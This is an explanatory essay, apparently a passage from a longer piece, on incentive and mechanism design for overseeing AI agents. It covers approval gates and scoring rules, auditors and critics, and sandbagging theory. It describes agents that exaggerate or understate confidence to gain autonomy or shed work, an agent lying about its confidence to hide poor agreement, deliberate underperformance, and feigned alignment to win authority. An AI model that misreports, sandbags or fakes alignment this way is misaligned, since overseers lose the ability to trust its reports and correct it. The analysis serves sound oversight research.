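The manager could instead ask the agent to report its chance of matching her on each request, and decide for herself which requests to take. Honest reports would supply the figure missing from B's record. If B reported 40% on each of 200 contested requests, she could expect 80 matches and calculate B's full agreement as 85.6%.

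A strictly proper scoring rule pays for such reports in a way that makes the agent's real probability the only report with the highest expected pay. The best-known example is the Brier score, −(r − ω)², where r is the reported probability and ω is 1 if the decision turns out to match and 0 if not. For an agent whose real chance is p, the average score is

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the agent does best by reporting r = p. If its real chance is 40% and it reports 60%, it loses 0.04 more on average than if it had reported 40%.

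The difficulty is that the report also determines whether the agent may act. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that gains from acting alone. The principal approves its action with probability q(r), which rises with the reported confidence. They call q the approval gate. The agent's payoff is

w_C · (Brier score) + w_A · q(r) · R,

where w_C is the weight on accurate reports, w_A the weight on acting alone, and R the reward for the task.

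The trilemma is that an agent can't always be helpful, calibrated and autonomous at once. A helpful agent always chooses the action with the highest task reward, a calibrated one reports its real probability of success, and an autonomous one always gets approval. The proof assumes only that on some tasks, even the best action's probability of success is below the approval threshold. An agent that is both helpful and calibrated will choose that action and report its low probability, so the gate will probably refuse it. The agent can give up autonomy by asking permission, calibration by exaggerating the probability of success, or helpfulness by choosing a safer action, if there is one.

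This result doesn't say how much an agent would exaggerate. The Brier score is flat around the truth, so a small misreport costs very little. An error of one percentage point costs 0.0001. Any slope in the gate gives the agent a larger gain than that for a small enough exaggeration. The best report is where the two balance, which is where the derivative of the payoff is zero:

−2w_C(r − p) + w_A · R · q′(r) = 0

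r = p + (w_A / 2w_C) · R · q′(r)

Here q′ is the slope of the gate. If R and the slope are both 1, the agent exaggerates by w_A/(2w_C). If acting alone has a fifth of the weight of accuracy, the exaggeration is 10 percentage points. Reducing w_A shrinks the exaggeration, but if the gate is smooth and rising, the exaggeration disappears only when w_A is zero.

With a sharp threshold t, an agent whose real chance p is below t can either report p and need permission, or report exactly t and act alone. It exaggerates if w_A · R > w_C(t − p)². Suppose R is 1, the weight on acting alone (w_A) is 4% of the weight on accuracy (w_C), and the threshold is 90%. The agent then reports 90% whenever its real chance is between 70% and 90%.

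### Exaggeration the manager can predict

The exaggeration follows a formula, so the manager can allow for it. Suppose she wants the agent to act only when its real chance of matching her is at least 90%, and w_A · R is 0.0025 times w_C. Lovén and colleagues show that she should set the threshold at 0.90 + √0.0025, or 95%. An agent with a 90% chance then just breaks even by claiming 95%, and an agent with a lower chance does better by telling the truth and handing over the request. The manager therefore receives the right requests, even though the agent reports 95% for every chance between 90% and 95%.

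Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove that a raised threshold of this kind works with every strictly proper score, even if the manager doesn't know how the agent's probabilities are distributed. The threshold fails if the agent values acting so much that it would exaggerate all the way to 100%, which happens in this example when w_A · R exceeds 0.01 · w_C. The manager does have to know how much the agent values acting. If this varies between requests, there may be no single threshold that works for all of them.

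The principal might prefer a gate that rises in a straight line. Under the Brier score, such a gate shifts every report by the same amount, except near 0 and 100%, so she could subtract the shift. But it would still approve some bad decisions and refuse some good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma show that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the best gate is never a straight line, so the principal's best rule gives the agent a reason to misreport.

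The manager may therefore still be able to send the right requests to herself, even though the trilemma rules out honest reports on every request when the agent acts alone on all of them. The trilemma is a bigger problem if she wants to use the reports as evidence about the agent, because she can't take them at face value.

Misreporting is also slow to detect, because the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the agent's reported confidence and its real accuracy. Lovén and colleagues use a bound under which about 600 observations are enough to detect a 10-point exaggeration with at most a 5% risk of either kind of error, and about 2,400 are enough for a 5-point one. They prove that no test can avoid this inverse-square growth when the reported confidence is well away from 0 and 100%. If 200 of every 1,000 requests are contested, detecting the 5-point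 exaggeration would take 12,000 requests, and the agent would have to draft a decision on every contested one.

### What the 540 configurations tested

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B with 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They sampled up to 32 answers to each question and calculated a confidence for each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to its words. They had earlier tried asking the model to state its confidence, but this failed because the stated confidence was 100% for 93% of the selected answers.

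A selection program then picked the answer with the highest payoff, which combined the Brier score with a bonus for confidence above a threshold. The researchers varied the number of sampled answers (six values), the size of the bonus (six), the threshold (three) and the random seed (five), for a total of 540 configurations.

Without the bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the average squared error of the confidence scores, compared with taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, the error was 41% higher than with no bonus. On questions where the model's usual success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the selected answers had confidence just above the threshold, between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. The exaggeration of confidence grew with the bonus and then levelled off, as the formula for a sharp threshold predicts.

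These effects disappeared when the program picked answers at random. A fifth prediction, that exaggeration would be concentrated on hard questions, also held under random selection, so this pattern probably reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on such questions. All five predictions also held for two other models, Gemma 2 and Yi, each with 9 billion parameters, though the evidence that exaggeration grows with the bonus was weaker. The researchers changed the statistical tests for two predictions after first choosing them, but disclosed this and archived both versions.

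In this experiment, a program that knew the right answers chose among responses the model had already written, so no model learned to exaggerate. The results show that choosing responses by this payoff favours inflated confidence, but not whether training with it would teach a model to inflate its reports. Lovén and colleagues prove that training would push an honest model towards exaggeration under certain mathematical conditions, but they haven't yet tested this.

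### When the agent gains from handing over a case

An agent protecting its agreement score may gain from being relieved of a request, which reverses the sign of the misreport. Let w_D be what this relief is worth to the agent. The best report becomes

r = p − (w_D / 2w_C) · q′(r),

so the agent understates its confidence. Lovén and colleagues note that the same formula gives this result if the agent's reward falls as its reported confidence rises. Their theorem on how training pushes reports upwards assumes the opposite.

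Suppose the threshold is 90% and an agent has a 97% chance of matching the manager on a routine request. It can hand the request over by claiming slightly less than 90%. It loses about 0.07², or 0.0049, times the weight on accuracy (w_C), so it will do this if relief is worth more than that. The manager can correct for this by lowering the threshold. If relief is worth 0.0025 times w_C, which is 0.05² times w_C, she can lower it by 5 points to 85%. An agent with a chance above 90% then gains nothing by understating it, while one with a chance between 85% and 90% will still claim less than 85% and hand the request over, as she wants.

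B doesn't need to understate its confidence on contested requests, because its real 40% chance already sends them to the manager. But if she uses the reports to estimate B's full agreement, honest reports will expose B. B could instead claim 85%, which is still below the 90% threshold and is what A would honestly report. If someone scores the report against a draft decision, B loses 0.45², or about 0.20, each time it tells this lie. If nobody scores reports on deferred requests, B loses nothing. A reward for honest confidence therefore depends on drafts or forced answers as much as the agreement score does.

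### Fixing the rule or separating the roles

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is commitment. Before the agent reports anything, the principal sets which actions the agent may take alone and which tasks it must pass to someone competent. In the refund shop, the manager could require the agent to send her every request that arrives after the deadline or is worth more than £200. The agent can't game such a rule as long as it depends only on facts that somebody else can check, and not on the agent's own judgement about, for example, whether a request is "ambiguous".

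A rule based on facts is crude because it sends some easy requests to the manager and leaves some hard ones with the agent. The commitment that Lovén and colleagues analyse sorts requests more precisely because it also uses the agent's reported confidence. But they assume that something forces the agent to report honestly, and they say that the agent's payoff alone would not.

The second remedy is to have a separate party, called a critic, report the confidence. The agent proposes a decision, the critic estimates the chance that the decision is right, and the gate uses that estimate. The critic's reward depends only on how accurate its estimates are, so it has no reason to overstate or understate that chance. In the refund shop, a second model could predict whether B's draft would match the manager's decision, and send her the requests where a match was unlikely.

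The critic needs as much information about the agent's chances as the agent has. If its estimates are slightly noisy, the share of requests it misdirects grows in proportion to the noise, while its loss on the accuracy score grows with the square of the noise. Cutting the noise to a tenth would cut that loss to a hundredth but reduce misdirected requests only to a tenth. A critic can therefore have an excellent accuracy score and still misjudge many requests near the threshold. To learn B's chances on contested requests, it would also need examples of B's decisions on them.

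A separate agent that decides which cases to escalate may also have its own incentives. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one model to solve problems and another, the auditor, to decide which answers to escalate for a closer check. The auditor receives a reward for catching bad answers and a penalty for each check. If the solver rarely misbehaves, checking stops being worthwhile for the auditor, which gives the solver more reason to misbehave.

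Suppose an auditor gains 1 for each catch and loses 0.1 for each check, with no further penalty for a false alarm. At equilibrium, where neither the auditor nor the solver gains by changing its own behaviour, the solver behaves well 90% of the time. If the solver gains 0.2 by misbehaving and loses 1 when caught, the auditor checks 20% of its answers. Doubling the solver's loss reduces the checks to 10%, but the solver misbehaves just as often because its rate of misbehaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

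Because models in training may not settle at this balance, Agarwal and colleagues adjust both models' rewards as training proceeds. With Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, this reduced hallucinated answers by as much as 52% relative to their best baselines. It also avoided the near-total abstention they saw when training the solver alone.

### Restoring honest forecasts by randomising

Economists and computer scientists faced a related problem when designing markets in which forecasts guide decisions. Suppose the manager asks an adviser how likely a dissatisfied customer is to return after a refund and after only an apology. She then chooses the option with the higher forecast. The real chances are 60% with a refund and 10% with an apology. She observes only the result of the option she chooses, so she can score only that forecast. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*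 (2012) explains that an ordinary proper score doesn't produce honest forecasts here.

An honest adviser's expected loss under the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because the manager chooses the refund and its result is hard to predict. If the adviser claims that a refund has only a 5% chance of working, the manager chooses the apology instead. The adviser's honest 10% forecast for the apology has an expected loss of only 0.09. The adviser has no preference between refunds and apologies but still gains by steering the manager towards the more predictable option.

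Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can make complete honesty strictly the best policy when the principal always picks the best-looking option. Chen and colleagues described a way to avoid this problem in 2014. The principal gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the score by the probability she gave to the option she chose.

Suppose the manager follows the better forecast 95% of the time and takes the other option 5% of the time. She multiplies the score by 20 when she takes the unlikely option, and by about 1.05 otherwise. The probabilities cancel, so the adviser's expected loss is the sum of the losses on both forecasts, whichever option the manager favours. That sum is 0.33 for honest forecasts and 0.63 with the lie about refunds. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters don't need to know the probabilities, provided they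 trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. The drawback is that the manager must sometimes take the option she believes is worse.

The repair works because the designer provides the whole score and can rescale it. Lovén and colleagues note that the designer can't rescale a stake that belongs to the agent. Suppose relief from a request is worth 0.05 to B, with the weight on accuracy set to 1, and a report below the threshold raises the chance of relief from 5% to 95%. Understating then gains B 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 on average, enough to justify a misreport of up to 21 percentage points. Randomising weakens this incentive only by making the reports matter less. If the chances were 40% and 60%, the largest worthwhile misreport would be 10 points, but the manager would miss 40% of the requests she wanted to see.

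*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) deals with this kind of stake. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall that belongs to the forecaster's relative. If the mayor knows what the indoor booking is worth to the forecaster, she can set the payments so that the forecaster's total gain, including the value of the booking, acts as a proper score. In B's case, the manager would charge B 0.05 for each deferral. Unlike the price at the start of the section, this charge cancels B's private gain, while the manager's threshold accounts for her time.

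Boutilier also shows that a principal who is unsure of the expert's stake can't guarantee honest reports but can limit how far they depart from the expert's true beliefs. In the refund example, if the charge is wrong by at most 0.01, B gains nothing from a misreport of more than 10 points.

Lovén and Tarkoma explain why such a charge may not be available in practice. The party that grants an agent permission to act often doesn't control the agent's score, which may come from a public benchmark or an already trained reward model. The agent's stake may also be something no payment can offset. A designer who controls training can subtract points for deferrals, but can't directly find out what hiding a goal is worth to the agent.

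### Abilities an agent can hide but not fake

An agent can easily misreport its confidence, but some evidence is hard to fake. An agent that can predict the manager's decisions on contested requests can hide that ability by handing the requests back, but an agent without the ability will rarely match her decisions by luck. If B has a 40% chance of matching her on each request, it would match her on at least 17 out of 20 about once in 21,000 attempts.

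Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, consider a designer who knows neither what an AI agent wants nor what it can do. Their theory builds on the fact that a more capable agent can pass every test a less capable one can and can also fail on purpose, while the less capable agent can't pass the harder tests. They prove that the designer loses nothing by considering only schemes in which the agent does best by honestly revealing its goals and abilities and then following instructions. Such a scheme must also deter combined deceptions, such as hiding an ability during tests and then using it against instructions.

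The theory also applies to sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on a test. In the model, the agent observes a quantity and picks a number. The designer wants the number to equal the quantity, but the agent prefers one that is higher by a fixed bias. The agent's capability is the highest number it can pick. The designer caps what the agent may pick, based on the capability it has shown. Honest performance is possible only if the cap never falls as demonstrated capability rises. Otherwise the agent would do worse on purpose to get a higher cap.

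How much testing helps depends on how bias varies with capability. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with capability, testing is no better than giving every agent the same cap. In one of their illustrations, bias rises from 0.22 at a capability of 0.8 to 0.30 at a capability of 1. If the designer could see each agent's capability and bias, the best caps would be 0.78 for the weaker agent and 0.70 for the stronger one, so the stronger agent would pretend to be the weaker one to get the higher cap. When bias falls with capability, the best cap rises, and testing achieves as much as if the designer could see the agent's capability and bias.

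This suggests that the refund agent should gain authority as it demonstrates more agreement on contested requests, but never for handing requests back. If the manager instead responded to a good record with tighter restrictions, an agent that wanted freedom would have a reason to hide its ability by deferring.

A good record still wouldn't prove that the agent shares the manager's goal. The sandbagging example assumes that anyone who knows an agent's capability also knows its bias, but in the refund shop the two could vary separately. If B learned to predict the manager well, it could match her on 20 contested requests while still preferring revenue, then follow its preference once it had more authority. In the theory of Bergemann and colleagues, agents can pretend to be more aligned than they are, and only capability is impossible to fake.

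Bergemann and colleagues describe their paper, dated September 2026, as preliminary. The sandbagging example includes no experiment with a real model, and it assumes that the agent observes the quantity perfectly and that the designer can commit to a policy in advance. The theory guarantees only that honesty is one stable behavior for the agent, so an agent could settle on another. They note that repeated selection during training could also produce sandbagging, even if the agent has no strategic awareness.
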